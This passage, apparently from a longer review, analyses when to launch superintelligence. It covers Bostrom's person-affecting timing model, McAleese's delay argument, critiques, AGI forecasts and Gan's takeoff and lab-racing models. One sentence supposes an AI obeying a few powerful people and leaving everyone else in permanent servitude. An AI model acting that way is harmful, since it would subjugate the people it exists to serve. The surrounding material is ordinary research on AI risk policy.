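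With k at 10% and m at 0.1%, that is about 1%. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. From 50%, it takes 39 years, with a 4% chance of extinction from other causes in that time. If m is constant, even a very dangerous launch is better in the long run than never launching, because the background risk would otherwise make extinction certain.

An actor that faces more danger while it waits will accept a riskier launch. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at a 9% risk, after 17 years instead of 39. This is rational for the government, but it exposes everyone else to nine times the ideal risk.

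This gap could make it dangerous to publish safety methods. Suppose the launch risk is 15% and a new method cuts it to 8%. The government would then launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait. But without the method, the government would have launched five years later at 9% risk, so publication makes things worse only if something would have stopped the government during those five years.

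### Delay and other existential risks

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk could be 90% or more with no alignment work. His lower limit was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI this century, which already accounts for a lot of future safety work. He guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

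McAleese argued that waiting a year reduces total risk if AI risk falls by more than the other existential risks add during that year. Some of those other risks, including asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, build up slowly for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Using Ord's figures, he put them together at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly reduction in AI risk from alignment research. He thought humanity could wait a thousand years without much added risk if these were the only other dangers.

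McAleese was less sure about dangerous new technologies, such as engineered viruses. Ord's estimates of the risks from these add up to about 8% over the century, close to the 10% for AI, and McAleese concluded that delay might help or harm depending on which total was larger. But his condition compares yearly changes in risk, not totals for the century. Spread evenly, 8% a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so his numbers clearly favour delay.

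The exception is when another dangerous technology is about to arrive. Suppose it carries an 8% risk, AI risk stands at 30%, and a successful superintelligence would make the new technology safe. Launching before it arrives gives a 70% chance of survival. Waiting adds the 8% risk, so a delay improves the odds only if it lasts until AI risk has fallen below 24%, which takes about six years if it falls by one percentage point a year. A shorter delay would be worse than launching immediately.

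McAleese's preferred solution is to slow down the other dangerous technologies too. He also warns that hardware would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so many more groups might be able to build superintelligence by the end of it.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that existential risk matters above all because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In his 2026 paper, he instead looks for the launch date that is best for only the people who already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts people who may or may not come into existence. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

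Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these numbers, launching increases life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

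He then allows waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, P falls at the continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

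The first part is the time lived before the launch and the second is the time lived after it. E is highest when

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is almost the 2021 rule, but it uses each person's ordinary chance of dying (2.5% a year) instead of humanity's chance of extinction (0.1% a year). The acceptable risk is therefore much higher. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19%, compared with 1% under the 2021 rule.

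| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

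(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, a misprint that a reader found by recalculating it.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during that year. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting for the risk to fall much lower, but that happens soon. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait the formula justifies is about 9.6 years, when research removes about 8% of the risk each year.

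Bostrom adds several refinements, which partly cancel out. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries gained count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 21%.

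The best date also depends on a person's age. If the launch risk falls 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would accept a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it was 13%. Old, ill and poor people generally gain more from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, makes the best date earlier.

### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

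Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. He therefore separates the time until AGI is available from any pause before full deployment. In his examples, research removes 70% of the risk a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

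Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50% today, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the two fast periods end. The risk falls to 39% by the time AGI arrives and to 20% by the launch.

If the decision-maker can also speed up AGI, the best plan in this example is to get AGI immediately instead of after five years, then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone has much control over when AGI arrives, so he puts more emphasis on the pause.

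This plan raises the risk that humanity does not survive the launch from 20% to 26%. It is still better for people alive today, because fewer of them die before the launch, and their chance of living to see a successful one rises from 68% to 72%. In this example, whether hurrying is right depends on whether only people alive today count.

The plan also assumes that an AGI does no harm before its launch, whereas in Gan's takeoff model a company's existing systems are dangerous during a pause. Bostrom tests a version in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, doubling the ordinary death rate. The 1.3-year pause in the example stays the same, but with a starting risk of 80% the best pause falls from 2.2 years to 1.3.

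He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how risky the system is and learns from tests. This decision-maker should choose a policy rather than a fixed date, launching soon if the system keeps passing the tests and waiting if it keeps failing them. If AGI is five years away and progress before it is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk. The benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to stop when a system fails.

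### The argument about future generations

Under McAleese's estimates, the best launch date depends heavily on whose interests count. Launching now carries a 50% risk, and waiting a year lowers it by one point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of 1.25 points. Launching immediately is therefore best under Bostrom's person-affecting formula. On the same estimates, someone who wanted only to prevent extinction would wait about half a century, until the risk was gone.

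Both positions have a serious moral case. If the launch is delayed 39 years, as in the first example, more than 60% of the people now alive will die before it. Defenders of the person-affecting view think it is wrong to treat those deaths as negligible compared with the interests of people who may never exist. On the impersonal view, extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing, and no gain in lifespan for the living can make up for that. A critic on the forum LessWrong added that earlier generations, if they had reasoned as Bostrom does, would have gambled humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality.

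The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out future generations even though many living people care about them. He doubts that an ordinary person would trade even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He calls the paper's statement that it takes only one perspective "a kind of deniability clause" for reckless advice.

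Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing separately. His earlier papers had analysed the impersonal stance separately too. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He replied to the objection that people care about their children by saying that they also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch.

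That last reply covers only relatives who are already alive. One commenter modeled people who also care somewhat about later generations by letting them give up 10% of their life expectancy for a safer launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk falls from 19% to about 6%. Near the best date for people alive now, a long extra delay reduces their life expectancy fairly little and greatly benefits everyone who might come after them.

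It is less clear that people would make this sacrifice. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants asked plainly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Neither kind of evidence measures how much lifespan people would give up.

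An impersonal perspective doesn't settle the launch date either. Bostrom once proposed that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this principle because people can also influence the long-term future in other ways. The 2021 rule treats every future that humanity survives as equally good. If a hurried launch tended to produce a worse society, even without killing anyone, that would be a reason to wait past the 1% mark.

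Some living people could also end up worse off than dead. A commenter suggested that AI might obey a few powerful people and leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formulas have no outcome below zero years of life, so they can't represent a life worse than death. They also assume that life extension reaches everyone.

### Assumed rates and limited control

The waiting times depend on rates of safety progress that nobody has measured. When his numbers were criticized, Bostrom advised readers not to focus on them too closely, since the models are meant to illustrate general patterns.

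The pattern can change depending on how progress is spread over time. In Bostrom's basic model, research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, so the risk falls by less each year. Under the WIDE difficulty distribution, the chance of a solution instead rises by 3.6 percentage points every year. If launching without a solution means certain death, someone who cares only about living people should then wait the full 28 years until alignment is solved, even though half of those people will have died by then. If risk follows Bostrom's curve, starting near 100% and falling by 10% a year, the wait is only 16 years.

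The advice to hurry towards AGI likewise depends on the expected burst of progress. If the risk started at 50% and research removed 5% of the risk each year throughout, Bostrom's basic formula would justify waiting almost nine years, so there would be no reason to skip the five years before AGI.

Medicine might also reduce the harm from waiting. Commenters complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that people could live much longer without superintelligence, through anti-aging treatments or by preserving their bodies until doctors can revive them. He agreed that progress in either would justify waiting longer, but noted that anti-aging research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. In one test, he assumes the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, which lengthens the best pause in the five-year example from 1.3 years to 6.3.

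One commenter feared that the launch would never come, because each year's decision-makers would repeat the calculation and wait as long again. Bostrom's basic formula avoids this problem because it sets a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of research brings that level closer. But he worries that healthy, comfortable leaders might keep postponing a launch that would benefit older and sicker people.

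In practice nobody controls the launch date alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which a player that waits lets its rival launch first. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months, while the pause in his five-year example lasts nearly 16 months.

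## How much the results depend on the arrival date

A new forecast can move every possible arrival date by the same amount, spread the dates further apart, or raise only the chance that AI arrives very soon. The median moves in the first case but may stay the same in the other two, so someone who follows only the median could miss those changes.

### Moving every date

Suppose dangerous AI arrives one year later in every scenario, and researchers solve alignment on the same date as before. The extra year changes the outcome only in scenarios where the solution would have come less than a year too late. The chance of success therefore rises by the probability of those near misses. If f is the probability density of the gap between the two dates (arrival minus solution), a small delay of δ years adds about

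f(0) × δ.

When the gap follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, f(0) equals φ(μ/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That height is never more than 0.4, so a year's delay adds at most about 0.4/σ to the chance of success. In the earlier example with ten-year standard deviations for both dates, σ is 14.1 years and a year's delay adds at most 2.8 percentage points. With three-year standard deviations, it can add up to 9.4 points. A delay matters most when the race is close and forecasters know both dates well.

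In a model with a research stock, f(0) is the yearly gain in the chance of a solution, averaged over the possible arrival dates. That gain is 3.6 percentage points whatever the arrival date under WIDE, which spreads the difficulty of alignment between 1 and 1,000 times today's research stock. It varies with the arrival date under NARROW, which has a median difficulty of 12 times today's stock.

### Spread and tails

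Under WIDE, the chance of a solution rises in a straight line, so arriving a year early costs exactly as much as arriving a year late gains. If the stock grows at a rate k, the chance of success is

k × (mean arrival time) / ln 1,000,

however uncertain the arrival date is, provided that nearly all the possible dates fall within the next 28 years. Under NARROW, the chance follows a bell curve for the solution date, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 4.

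| Mean arrival, years from now | Standard deviation | Chance of a solution first, WIDE | Chance of a solution first, NARROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 3 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 0 | 36% | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 36% | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 54% | 84% |
| 15 | 6 | 54% | 76% |

(About 5% of the curve lies in the past in the second and fourth rows. Correcting for this changes the WIDE figures by less than half a point.)

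Moving the expected arrival of AI from 5 years away, with a standard deviation of 3, to 10 years away, with a standard deviation of 6, doubles the chance of success under WIDE and triples it under NARROW. Uncertainty about the date raises the chance of success under NARROW when AI is expected early, because a later arrival than expected would raise it more than an earlier one would lower it. When AI is expected late, uncertainty lowers the chance of success.

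Real forecasts have a longer late tail than a bell curve. The AI Futures Project attributes this to slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years, which spreads the late dates over more years. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave 2027 to 2195 as his 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence. The mean of such a distribution is a poor guide to the chance of success. If AI has a 90% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 10% chance of arriving in 150, the mean is 19.5 years, and putting that mean into the formula for WIDE gives a 71% chance of success. The true figure is 26%, because years after the 28th don't raise the chance of success.

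Changes at the early end of the forecast matter much more. If the median is 10 years, moving 25% of the probability from year 9 to year 2 leaves the median unchanged but lowers the chance of success by 6 percentage points under WIDE and 9 under NARROW. Making every date 1.7 years earlier would have about the same effect.

Even a forecast given a minority of the weight can shift the early part of a combined forecast. In 2022 Cook combined his two forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which had medians of 2027 and 2039. Giving the earlier one a quarter of the weight moved the median from 2039 to 2033, and the date by which AGI had a 25% chance of arriving from 2030 to 2027.

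### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters use "AGI" for quite different systems, so a modeller has to check what each date refers to. The earliest dates are for the least demanding milestones. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. He means AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Metaculus's September 2027 median is for weak AGI, the easier of its two milestones.

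The takeoff period in Gan's models starts with the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates. The group's median estimates of the time from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts range from 9 to 18 months. Counting only the later system as dangerous would add 3 to 5 points to the chance of a solution under WIDE.

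Surveys of larger groups give much later dates. The latest large survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date is 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey.

A 2026 forecasting panel was at least as cautious. It defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The experts' median forecast was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047 and an 80% chance that AGI arrives (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

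The table shows the chance that researchers have solved alignment by each median date, counting from December 2026. It treats every milestone as if it were the dangerous one.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | WIDE | NARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | September 2027 | 3% | 1% |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Under 4% | About 1% |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 6% | 2% |
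| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Stronger AGI | November 2030 | 14% | 7% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 | 74% | Over 99% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top experts at most non-physical work | 2047 | 74% | Over 99% |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 85% | Over 99% |

The choice of forecast can therefore change the modeled result from near-certain failure to near-certain success. The forecasts concern different milestones, but that explains only part of the difference between their dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its earlier survey asked when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task, a milestone close to the one AI researchers were asked about. The median answer was 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median. According to Epoch AI's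 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, typical participants in the survey were junior AI professionals who worried about AI risk, and participants forecast the 2025 results on AI research benchmarks fairly accurately.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Accurate forecasts over 18 months don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI, but these results are a reason to give less weight to the two panels' dates in the late 2040s.

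A modeller who isn't sure which group to believe should average the chances of success, not the dates. If mid-2030 and 2047 are equally likely, the chance of success under NARROW is about 52%, but putting the average date into the formula gives 70%. Under WIDE, both methods give 44%.

If AI will probably arrive very soon, nearly all the remaining chance of success comes from the scenarios in which it arrives later. Legg's estimate implies a 35% chance that it arrives in 2028 or later. If a late arrival is ten years away and an early one is six months away, the chance of success is 14% under WIDE and 18% under NARROW. The early scenario contributes only about one percentage point to each total. A funder in this position might do more good by planning for a late arrival than by trying to improve the outcome of an early one, unless it can delay the early arrival or greatly speed up research.

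These calculations use research growth of 25% a year and leave out any boost from AI labour, so they are pessimistic about early arrival dates if safety teams get a large share of that labour.

### Bates's early and late runs

Bates tested the effect of the arrival date by running his model with AI invented in 2024 and again with AI invented in 2070. An out-of-control catastrophe was about half as likely in the 2070 run. He estimated that each year of delay raises the chance that humanity survives to a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, but he doubted that his model was sophisticated enough to support that figure.

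This effect is much smaller than the 3.6 points a year under WIDE, largely because most of Bates's runs don't end in catastrophe. Without dates, only 9.8% of them end with out-of-control AI, so 0.1 points is about 1% of the runs where timing can matter. The respondents' dates also varied widely. In a close race, a gain of 1% a year would correspond to a gap with a standard deviation of about 40 years.

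### Gan's tests of takeoff length and risk

Gan's models start at the Automated Coder and don't include its calendar date. Gan varies the length of the takeoff period, normally 18 months, and the risk at full speed, normally 75%. The table compares the main results, with risk ceilings from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and competition between laboratories from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The last row comes from Gan's paper on dividing compute, which is about whether customers or capability research should give up the compute for extra safety work. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than a certain share of all compute after the takeoff.

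| Result | Different takeoff lengths | Lower risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity that any policy needs to keep both a risk ceiling and a one-year limit on delay | 0.57 at 18 months, 0.50 at 36 | Still 0.57 at 25%, 10% and 5% |
| Productivity at which learn-then-replay keeps both promises | 0.69 at 18 months, 0.59 at 36 | Still 0.69 |
| Risk with racing laboratories, compared with a common rule | 77% and 10% at 9 months; 66% and 4% at 36 | 25% and 4% |
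| Share of the extra risk due to the contest for the prize | 65% to 66% from 9 to 36 months | 44% at 25% |
| Share of compute above which customers should pay for safety | 61% at 9 and 36 months, 63.5% at 18 | Still 63.5% |

A common rule does better than racing in every test in the table. The tests also don't change the conclusion that a government can't guarantee both a strict ceiling and a one-year limit on delay if safety research might be less than half as productive as Gan assumes.

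Some of the unchanged numbers are less reassuring than they look, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk at full speed. The ceiling falls from 0.0492 a month when that risk is 75% to 0.0018 when it is 5%. The final model is always about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the productivity needed can't change. Gan didn't test a lower risk with a fixed ceiling, which would be much easier to stay under.

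The tests of takeoff length have a similar limitation. For each length, Gan adjusts the model so that development at full speed still carries a 75% risk. The results therefore can't show whether a 36-month takeoff is safer than an 18-month one, only whether the same policies work in both.

Other results do change. With a 36-month takeoff, customers lose 43% of five years of services under learn-then-replay instead of 13%, because they get nothing until month 48. If half of what researchers learn early no longer applies by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from month 2 to month 21. The finding that a risk ceiling can backfire also weakens. At half the assumed productivity, a company that slows down only at the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points in the 18-month case but lowers it by 0.3 points in the 36-month case.

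The explanation of why laboratories race is less secure than the finding that racing is dangerous. At a risk of 25%, the laboratories' neglect of harm to their rivals explains more of the extra risk than the contest does. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value for the contest's sensitivity makes laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, because they would spend more than that even without a prize. This calibration also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. At the usual sensitivity, laboratories facing a 9-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into capabilities and finish in 7 months.

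In Gan's model of a pause between countries, takeoff length hardly changes how long an agreement can last, while growth in compute matters far more. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

### What weakens or reverses the benefit of a later date

Later arrival looks very valuable in the running example because research keeps accumulating, all of it counts, and enough of it always solves the problem. The next table compares arrival in 5 years (standard deviation 3) with arrival in 10 (standard deviation 6) under weaker versions of those assumptions.

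| Assumption | WIDE, 5 years and 10 years | NARROW, 5 years and 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18% and 36% | 16% and 50% |
| Only research from the last three years before arrival counts | 10% and 28% | 7% and 36% |
| Strongly diminishing returns (Cook's central guess) | 5% and 11% | 2% and 6% |
| A 20% chance that alignment has no solution | 14% and 29% | 13% and 40% |

Research may be useful only if researchers do it on systems close to the dangerous ones. In this example, this limit barely reduces the value of a later arrival date, because the field grows 25% a year. At that rate, the last three years before AI arrives always produce about 53% of all the research done by then, so a later arrival still means much more useful work. If the workforce stayed the same size, those three years would produce the same amount of research whenever AI arrived, and delay would help only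 if it gave researchers longer with near-dangerous systems.

Low returns reduce the benefit of extra time much more. With Cook's central guess, five more years add about 5 percentage points instead of 18 or 34. The possibility that alignment has no solution lowers every chance of success, and the benefit of every extra year, by the same proportion.

A correlation between the date AGI arrives and the date alignment is solved can increase or reduce the benefit of delaying AGI, depending on its cause. If each date has a standard deviation of ten years and their correlation is 0.8, the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 6.3 years. In a close race, delaying AGI by a year without affecting alignment could then raise the chance that alignment is solved first by as much as 6.3 percentage points. But the dates may be correlated because alignment researchers need advanced systems to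 study. If each year's delay to AGI therefore delays alignment by 0.8 years, the gap grows by only 0.2 years and the gain is 1.3 points. If a one-year delay to AGI set alignment back by more than a year, for instance because funders lost interest, it would lower the chance of success.

An early date can also be evidence that alignment is easier, if AI arrives early because a simple method is enough to produce intelligence. With arrival in five years, halving the median difficulty under NARROW raises the chance of success from 16% to 33%, which is half the increase that would come from arrival in ten years instead of five.

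Delay can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In this case, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, minimum compute shares for customers and safety raise the risk by 5.4 points in an 18-month takeoff, and allowing only older AI in AI research raises it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute grows in the meantime and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause starting in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

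### Dates compared with difficulty and productivity

In the running example, it is easy to convert difficulty into time. If alignment is m times as hard as expected, the stock needs another

ln(m) / 0.25 years

to reach the threshold. Twice the difficulty costs 2.8 years and ten times the difficulty costs 9.2.

The two forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree by two years about when the Automated Coder will arrive, a difference equivalent to a factor of 1.6 in difficulty. Nobody can estimate difficulty that precisely, so uncertainty about difficulty matters far more than the choice between their forecasts. The gap between Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 is equivalent to a factor of about 250 in difficulty, nearly as large as the whole range of WIDE.

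Errors in estimating the difficulty of alignment can easily outweigh a five-year change in the arrival date. Suppose AI arrives in five years, give or take three. If alignment is ten times as hard as the modeller assumed, the chance of success is below 1% under both distributions. If it is a tenth as hard, the chance is 51% under WIDE and 80% under NARROW. At the assumed difficulty, doubling the time until arrival raises the chance only to 36% under WIDE and 50% under NARROW.

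Doubling the growth rate of research has the same effect as doubling the time available, because the size of the stock depends on the growth rate multiplied by the number of years. If AI is five years away, raising growth from 25% to 50% a year gives the same 36% and 50% as having ten years at 25%. This holds only if the faster growth starts now and the research it produces is equally useful.

In Gan's takeoff model, too, the benefit of a delay depends on how productive safety research is. Minimum compute shares that delay AI by a year cut the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points at the productivity Gan assumes, by 35 points at half that productivity and by 15 at a quarter. When laboratories race without any delay in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, doubling productivity from the assumed value lowers the risk from 75% to 44%, even though the laboratories respond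 by raising capability research from 50% to 95% of their compute.
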